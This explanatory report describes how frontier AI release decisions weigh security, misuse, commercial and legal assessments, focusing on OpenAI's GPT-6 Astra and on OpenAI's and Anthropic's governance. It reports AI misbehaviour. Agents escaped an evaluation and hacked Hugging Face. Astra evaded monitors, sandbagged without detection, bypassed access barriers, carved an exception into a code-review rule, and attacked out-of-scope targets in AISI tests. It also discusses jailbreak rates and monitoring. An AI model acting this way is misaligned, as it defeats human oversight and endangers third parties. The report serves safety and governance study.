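# How frontier AI release decisions combine security, misuse, economic and legal assessments

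## What a release decision is and the four assessments behind it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The release decision is the developer's choice of whether to make such a model available outside the company, to whom, and under what conditions. Specialists in security, misuse, business and law each write an assessment of their own question. A person or body, called the integrating decision-maker, then has to combine those assessments into one decision.

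OpenAI made such a decision about its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, a higher level than it had assigned to any previous model. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Over the next weeks it ran more tests, strengthened its protections against hostile users and unauthorised actions by the model, and delayed parts of the development and release. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical but that its protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and said that only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cyber functions. It released the model broadly two days later.

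### Release, internal deployment and restricted release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In this report, "release" means external deployment.

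Internal deployment needs its own scrutiny because a model can lead to severe harm before it has any customers. A thief can copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, before the public has heard of it. A model with strong hacking skills can also break out of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did so during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt its research environment and applied the new rules to Astra, which had not been involved.

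A restricted release goes only to selected users or withholds some capabilities. When Astra launched, ordinary customers got the model without its advanced cyber functions, which went to testers. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that defenders could start securing critical software early. A developer can also hold a model back altogether, as OpenAI did with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

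### The vocabulary of safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and responding to the results. OpenAI judged Astra under its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from December 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European law.

These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards or a stop. In Astra's case, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also counts if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI may still release a model that crosses this threshold, but it must have stronger safeguards in place during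 development and before launch.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as limiting access, protecting the weights, running a misuse classifier, or training the model to refuse. A misuse classifier is a program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

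Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards working. For Astra, it includes any of the other 8.5% that gets past the classifiers and account monitoring that back up the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a more worrying residual risk, which is that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

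Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists, including the risk from competitors' models. If a search engine gives an attacker the same help as the model, the marginal risk is small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that reasoning this way can produce "risk creep," in which total risk grows over several releases even though no single one adds enough to cross a threshold.

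A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One for Astra might begin with the claim that broad access will not lead to severe cyber harm. That claim would rest on two others, that hostile users cannot extract the model's dangerous skills and that the model will not attack anything on its own initiative. The jailbreak results would support the first. For the second, OpenAI could cite a test with planted targets, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra did so in none. Writing the argument out exposes its weak steps, in this case the inference from simulated targets to real ones. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous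 as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard.

A system card is a document of test results and safety findings that a developer publishes when it launches a model. In its 123-page card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged finding "concerning behavior" along many dimensions.

### The four assessments

| Assessment | Question | Usual authors | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
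| Security | Can anyone steal the weights, and can the model get out of the systems that contain it? | Security staff | A standard met or missed |
| Misuse | What harm could users do with the model, and how much of it would safeguards prevent? | Safety or preparedness staff, with outside experts | A threshold crossed; a probability and severity of harm |
| Commercial | What is release worth, and what do delay and safeguards cost? | Product and finance staff | A sum of money |
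| Legal | What must the developer do, disclose and answer for? | Lawyers and compliance staff | A duty, often with a deadline |

**Security.** To judge whether a model's weights could be stolen, assessors compare the results of penetration tests, outside audits and checks on who can reach the weights with a stated standard. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, requires that a model able to carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself be secured against weight theft by most malicious attackers. The draft exempts a model that is weaker than every model anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it. To test containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the sandbox, and it assesses each workload separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development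 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they did.

The **misuse** assessment covers what the model can do and what its safeguards stop. OpenAI writes separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, which its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews before judging the residual risk. Outsiders cannot always tell who writes these reports. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

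The capability tests on Astra show why one test is rarely enough for a release decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI could conclude from these results that the model had crossed a threshold, but not how likely a severe attack becomes once millions of people have the model. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to estimating the probability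 and severity of cyber harm, but its September posts on Astra contain no such probability.

Finance staff can base the **commercial assessment** on revenue, demand, computing costs and the timing of rivals' releases. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to media reports cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The weekly figure gives a rough scale for the cost of delaying one model by a week, though the actual loss would be smaller because customers would keep paying for existing models.

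Safeguards cost money too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a workload adds roughly 20% to the computing it uses. Computing is the largest expense in this business and took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. False alarms add to the expense. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In the same week, Anthropic was promising customers 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Other losses are hard to quantify. OpenAI has said that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and how far a developer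 falls behind depends on what its rivals do during the pause.

**Legal.** Lawyers apply statutes, regulators' codes and contracts to the facts in the other assessments. OpenAI has to document its risk assessment in a formal model report for models covered by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Liability is harder to determine. Anthropic has told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That warning is a legal disclosure, since a company that offers shares to the public must describe the risks to its business.

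### Why the four do not add up

The results of the four assessments can't be added together. For a model like Astra, the security team might certify that the weights are behind the required controls, while the misuse team finds that the model is over the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are strong but imperfect. Finance might estimate that a month's delay would cost $500 million, and the lawyers might list a report that the company must complete before launch. The thresholds rank Critical as worse than High but don't measure by how much, and the duty to report is the same whether the launch is worth a million dollars or a billion.

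Probability and money can be combined as an expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. Suppose a severe cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage. If release raises its probability by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million; if by 1 in 100,000, it is $1 million. A delay that costs $10 million is worthwhile only at the higher probability. Nobody currently has the data to tell which of two such probabilities is right. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and that the numerical ones often come from expert consultation, whereas nuclear engineers can draw on records of component failures. The expected loss also doesn't show that the developer receives the revenue while most of the damage falls on other people.

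Legal texts do not specify how to weigh different harms and benefits against one another. OpenAI's governance framework, which follows the statutes, counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These are alternative thresholds, so they do not imply a value of $20 million per life. Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to balance three considerations, but the company decides how much weight to give each. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists them as the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

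The assessments also affect one another. A stricter classifier reduces misuse but interrupts more paying customers. Limiting a function to testers changes the probability of harm, the revenue and perhaps the contracts. If a misuse finding undermines the company's reasons for accepting a risk, the company may have to update its model report. Each assessment therefore applies to only one form of release, and the specialists have to revise all four when that form changes. This is true whether the decision-maker combines them using minimum standards, weights or judgement.

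### What the frameworks cover and leave out

Published frameworks govern a narrow part of the release decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they suit risks that a model makes materially worse, that could cause harm on a very large scale, that have a credible path to happening, and that could unfold too quickly or irreversibly to correct later. In practice, this means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act dangerously on their own. OpenAI's governance framework adds harmful manipulation. A company's ordinary policies cover fraud, discrimination and most other everyday harms.

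The frameworks do constrain companies in the areas they cover. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down, and it treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. The weak point is the word "acceptable". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, found the structure better than before but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the text commits the company to little. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects that a company with a stake in the launch sets the thresholds, judges whether its model has crossed them and decides what to do then. Both criticisms apply to Astra. The capability threshold was public and detailed, but OpenAI itself judged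 that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The frameworks barely address commercial value. OpenAI's governance framework has no step for weighing revenue or the cost of delay against residual risk, and the Frontier Model Forum lists weighing benefits against harms among its unfinished work. The frameworks cover law more fully, mainly as compliance with AI safety statutes. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to its governance framework, but the framework has no procedure for assessing exposure to lawsuits or breach of contract before a launch. Investors get a fuller account of both subjects. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risk factors, including the possibility that a safety incident could lead to regulation and damage its reputation and business, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.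 The company also states in the filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

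## Who recommends, who decides and who can stop a release

A company's decision rights are its rules about who may do what in a decision. Five matter for a model release: the right to assess a risk, to recommend a course of action, to decide, to reverse the decision, and to be told about it. For example, a security chief who thinks a model's weights are badly protected can stop the launch if they have the right to reverse the decision, but if they can only recommend, the chief executive can launch anyway.

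OpenAI's decision rights are the easiest to trace because the company has published its procedure and two state attorneys general attached conditions to its 2025 restructuring.

### How OpenAI approves a model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the procedure. Staff run automated tests on a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for a closer study if the evidence is unclear. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, and report how well those safeguards work. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or different conditions of release. It sends its recommendation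 to "Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk for the company.

The group has little independence from the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". This keeps a slow or divided group from blocking an urgent decision, but the rules also allow a chief executive to approve a launch before the group has finished its work.

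Written records offer some protection. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though the company may withhold sensitive details. An employee who suspects a breach of the framework can file a concern. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, but it does not list the group's recommendation among the things it will disclose, so the public might never find out if Altman overruled the group.

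The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. The framework doesn't require the committee's approval before a launch, so a release goes ahead unless directors notice a problem and act in time.

In November 2026, OpenAI described these checks more loosely, writing that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Those determinations cover research and internal deployment as well as release, so the wording doesn't necessarily weaken the rule for launches, which requires the group to review every deployment the framework covers. But it leaves unclear how many decisions before release, such as letting employees use a new model, reach either body.

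Under OpenAI's governance framework, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel may each propose changes to that document, but they have no stated vote on a launch. For the approval of individual models, it refers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives only the advisory group a recommending role. Some of these officers may belong to the group, but neither document reserves a seat for them.

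European law also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. The governance framework has no procedure for cases where these directors object to a launch that Altman has approved.

### The power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has gained authority in stages. In September 2024, it became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

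A year later OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, and both set conditions for not doing so. The California Attorney General (2025) set out his conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the memorandum gives the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

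The memorandum's wording on thresholds makes the committee's power stronger than an ordinary power of review. Even if the advisory group had found Astra's safeguards sufficient, Altman had approved the launch, and every test result was within OpenAI's limits, the committee could have stopped the launch because its members thought the limits were wrong or distrusted the tests. A committee that could only enforce the framework would have had no grounds to object.

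Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee uses this power. OpenAI says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That explanation fits a decision by Altman, a recommendation he accepted, or an order from the committee.

The conditions also require the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide a question of safety or security. The directors must set aside shareholders' profits, so the commercial assessment should play no part in these decisions. Because the rule applies to directors, its effect on a particular release depends on whether the question reaches the board.

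OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It must also give both states' attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's governance rights, and either attorney general can go to court if they believe the company has broken the conditions.

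California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but on different grounds. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and names both the Foundation and the commercial company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, leading to the attack on Hugging Face, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered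 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

The suit shows that decision rights that apply only to releases leave a gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in a research environment, which didn't require anyone to approve a launch. The committee's authority over safety procedures might have covered those tests, but its power to halt a release would not have. The complaint also illustrates how little a right to information can yield in practice. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If the court grants the order that the Associated Press describes, requiring OpenAI to change its practices, a judge could also constrain the company's decisions.

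### Overlapping boards

The committee's members belong to the board of the Foundation, which owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. This gives the Foundation's board strong formal control, but many of the same people serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement with the attorneys general was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She also pointed out that companies have to disclose so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well they are governed.

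Two appointments respond to this criticism. Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Stokel-Walker presents these as steps OpenAI took because it recognised the problem. But Delaware's conditions, reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, also required OpenAI to have, within one year, at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not serve on the commercial board. Christiano joined about a month before that deadline. The remaining Foundation directors may sit on both boards.

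Even a board with clear authority may struggle to use it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode isn't evidence of how a safety veto would fare. It is an example of the opposition directors can expect if staff and investors side with the chief executive. Halting one launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive and would probably meet less resistance, though the committee would still be acting against the wishes of people who had been counting on the launch.

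### A rewrite that has yet to appear

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Hugging Face attack and the doubts about Astra had prompted the rewrite. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model behind the attack because it had underestimated what the model could do.

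The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework remains the best available statement of who decides on a release, since the company does not seem to have published a new version by mid-November. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company rated the model "Critical" under its safety framework, so the old categories were still in use.

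The delay matters because that text did not yet specify safeguards and security standards for Critical cyber capability, the level Astra reached. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until OpenAI has specified them. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, apparently without having made the update.

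OpenAI can argue that its August pause and the safeguards it then required kept to the purpose of the rule. But the company worked out its standard for a Critical model and judged Astra against it in less than a month, while a launch was waiting. A standard written earlier would have been harder to tailor to Astra. A formal amendment would not have brought in anyone new either, because the advisory group recommends and the chief executive or his designate decides on both framework changes and launches.

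### The dispute over the preparedness team

A recommendation also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. At OpenAI, the preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. What happened to the team is disputed, but the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of its planned share sale, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

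OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts say that separate leaders handle separate dangers, but they differ over whether those leaders still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain has it, or is at least the first person in a position to assemble it. Whether that is enough depends on the case. For example, a model that is good at both hacking and biology might help someone break into a laboratory's systems and then use what is there. Two specialists could each judge their half of that scenario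 tolerable, so someone has to look for such combinations before the advisory group meets.

Outside organisations are now taking on part of the assessment. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The agreements cover assessment, and OpenAI still makes the release decision.

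### Anthropic: from two signatures to a Risk Report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to name the people who made release decisions. Under version 2, which took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly determined whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the launch, but the policy did not require either body's consent. Because the two executives had to decide jointly, each executive in effect had a veto, which no member of OpenAI's advisory group has.

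Version 3 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all deployed models. The emphasis moved from ruling on one model at launch to continually reporting the company's total risk.

An assessment published two weeks before the rewrite suggests one reason for the change. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A written estimate of the risk may be more useful than a yes or no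 when testers can no longer say with confidence whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The drawback is that it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for a launch. Anthropic's summary of the changes covers what the company must write and who may check it, but not who approves a release. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. The summary doesn't identify who can make that decision.

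The Trust gained its clearest role in version 3.2, later the same month. It can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for external reviewers and brief it regularly. These powers help the trustees check the evidence behind a release, but do not let them cancel a launch. If they doubted a report's conclusion about cyber risk, for instance, they could call for a second opinion and reject a reviewer they considered too close to the company.

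### The Trust, the founders and the prospectus

The Trust's greater power is over the board. Anthropic designed it to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three. According to the prospectus Anthropic issued before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so in practice they choose those three. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties.

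If the trustees thought a coming launch was reckless, they could replace some or all of their four directors with people who agreed, and the new majority could tell the chief executive to wait or dismiss him if he refused. Each step takes time, and a launch can happen in a day. The threat of replacement may still matter, because a chief executive who knows that the trustees choose most of the board has a reason to listen to them early. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can halt a release without replacing anyone.

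Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, and "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier told Stokel-Walker could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

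Anthropic explains at length in its prospectus who elects whom, but Stokel-Walker found that the document doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and potentially dangerous model. Frazier knew of no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

By 2025, all five of these companies had safety policies with capability thresholds and measures to protect model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their 2025 policies differed in how precisely they assigned the release decision.

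Microsoft gave the release decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, who received the test results and a written recommendation. At Google DeepMind, a model that had reached a threshold could go to general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. Meta left approval to a leadership team, which could also require more tests or safeguards. xAI planned to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but its plan was clearer about who would work to reduce a risk than about who could accept it.

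Amazon required its evaluators to report any model that crossed a threshold to the senior vice president for the team developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This ensured that the people responsible for three of the four assessments saw the same finding at the same time. The requirement did not by itself allow the chief security officer or legal counsel to stop the launch.

These policies can go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, so a 2025 policy is weak evidence of who makes release decisions at any of the five companies now.

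### OpenAI's and Anthropic's decision rights compared

| Right | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Safety staff; outside evaluators on some questions | Staff, through Risk Reports; external reviewers, whose selection the Trust must approve |
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Not identified in the company's summary of version 3 |
| Decide | Chief executive or his designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer jointly under version 2; unclear in the summary of version 3 and in the prospectus |
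| Reverse | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release; the board, which can reverse any decision | The board, through its general authority over executives; the Trust only indirectly, by replacing four of the seven directors |
| Be told | The committee; employees who ask for a summary; the public, for major launches | The Trust, through regular briefings; the public, through Risk Reports |

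## Preparing the security and misuse assessments

The people who approve a release seldom run the tests themselves, so they rely on specialists to turn test results into conditions such as "no internet access" or "testers only". The specialists describe a threat, measure whether the model could carry it out, compare the result with a capability threshold, test the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) splits this work into two rounds. Every model gets a capability assessment, but only a model that crosses a threshold needs the second round, in which the developer tests safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

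OpenAI went through both rounds with Astra in less than four weeks. OpenAI's announcements give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Some Astra work met the new requirements, but much of it did not | The rest stayed on hold, as did the largest planned training run |
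| 28 August | The new requirements were in place for the large run | OpenAI restarted it |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | OpenAI announced a release that would withhold the most advanced cyber functions from most users; it launched Astra two days later |

### Stating the threat

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how, and with what help from the AI model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses much the same tests as the Frontier Model Forum to decide which dangers to track, and also requires that testers be able to measure the ability behind the harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an assessment has to state which definition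 it uses.

A model at OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, so the concern is that criminals could launch many more of them. At the Critical level, OpenAI worries that one person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The same hacking skill therefore needs two assessments. If a customer asks Astra to break into a power company, the danger is misuse, which refusals, classifiers and account checks can reduce. If Astra is running in OpenAI's research clusters, the danger is that it breaks out of its sandbox or disables the monitors. According to OpenAI's framework, a model able to do this could undermine the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. Isolation, restricted network access and encrypted weights help against this second danger, but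 filtering customers' requests does not.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the security and misuse assessments can differ. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. But the agents were running inside the company, where those safeguards gave no protection.

Astra might break into another company's server to fix a program for an ordinary customer, a case that involves neither a malicious customer nor a research cluster. OpenAI calls this misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developer's intentions, and treats it as a distinct route to harm both before and after release. Its framework has separate safeguards for malicious users, misaligned models and security. A company with only a security team and a misuse team needs to explicitly assign misalignment to one of them, or each may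 assume that the other is handling it.

### Testing Astra's skills

A capability test should find the most a model can do, which may be far more than it does for an ordinary user. Testers therefore give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, and remove the safeguards that would make it refuse, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's published results from hacking tests of Astra come from the configuration planned for Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. Testing the default version would have measured Astra's refusals as well as its skills.

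OpenAI took only a few days of tests and expert assessments to reach its first finding, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. This required less evidence than finding that Astra was Critical. Acting on it was the cautious choice, because waiting for proof would have left a model that might be able to break out of its environment running under the old controls. The risk of acting early was losing some weeks of work if Astra turned out to be weaker.

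Test scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without the monitors detecting it. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who cannot get around sandbagging should use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A model cannot fake a working attack in the same way, but it may have succeeded because it saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from newer browser flaws.

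By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. Besides the browser attack, Astra had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the examples in the announcement come from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could also break into, say, the control systems of a power grid, and it was again safer to assume that it could.

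### Testing the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests show which safeguards are weak, and combined tests show what an attacker would face. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on forbidden cyber requests measures one safeguard, the model's own refusals.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and classifiers or account monitoring would catch some of them. But a single refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI therefore also ran tests in which attackers adapted their approach over several messages, and the model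 passed only if it withstood every attempt up to a fixed limit. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests. The attackers differed from the ones OpenAI had used in training, so the result suggests that Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar tricks.

To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave Astra office tasks that contained an obstacle, such as an "access denied" message, and checked whether Astra looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged response, Astra added an exception to a rule that allowed only reviewed code to go live, then tried to launch unreviewed code.

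The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a less reassuring result than OpenAI did in its own test, described earlier, where Astra attacked none of the planted targets. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking tests that were very hard to solve and in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to plant malicious code in software that many other people use. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

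These results can all be correct, because they cover different situations. OpenAI planted two services close to the assigned task, while AISI offered what looked like the open internet. A decision-maker who saw only OpenAI's zero would be too confident that Astra stays within bounds. AISI's result also suggests requiring, as a condition of release, that anyone using Astra for security testing spell out what is off limits. That requirement would not be enough on its own, since Astra usually considered the task's limits in its reasoning but sometimes ignored them anyway.

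### Judging what risk remained
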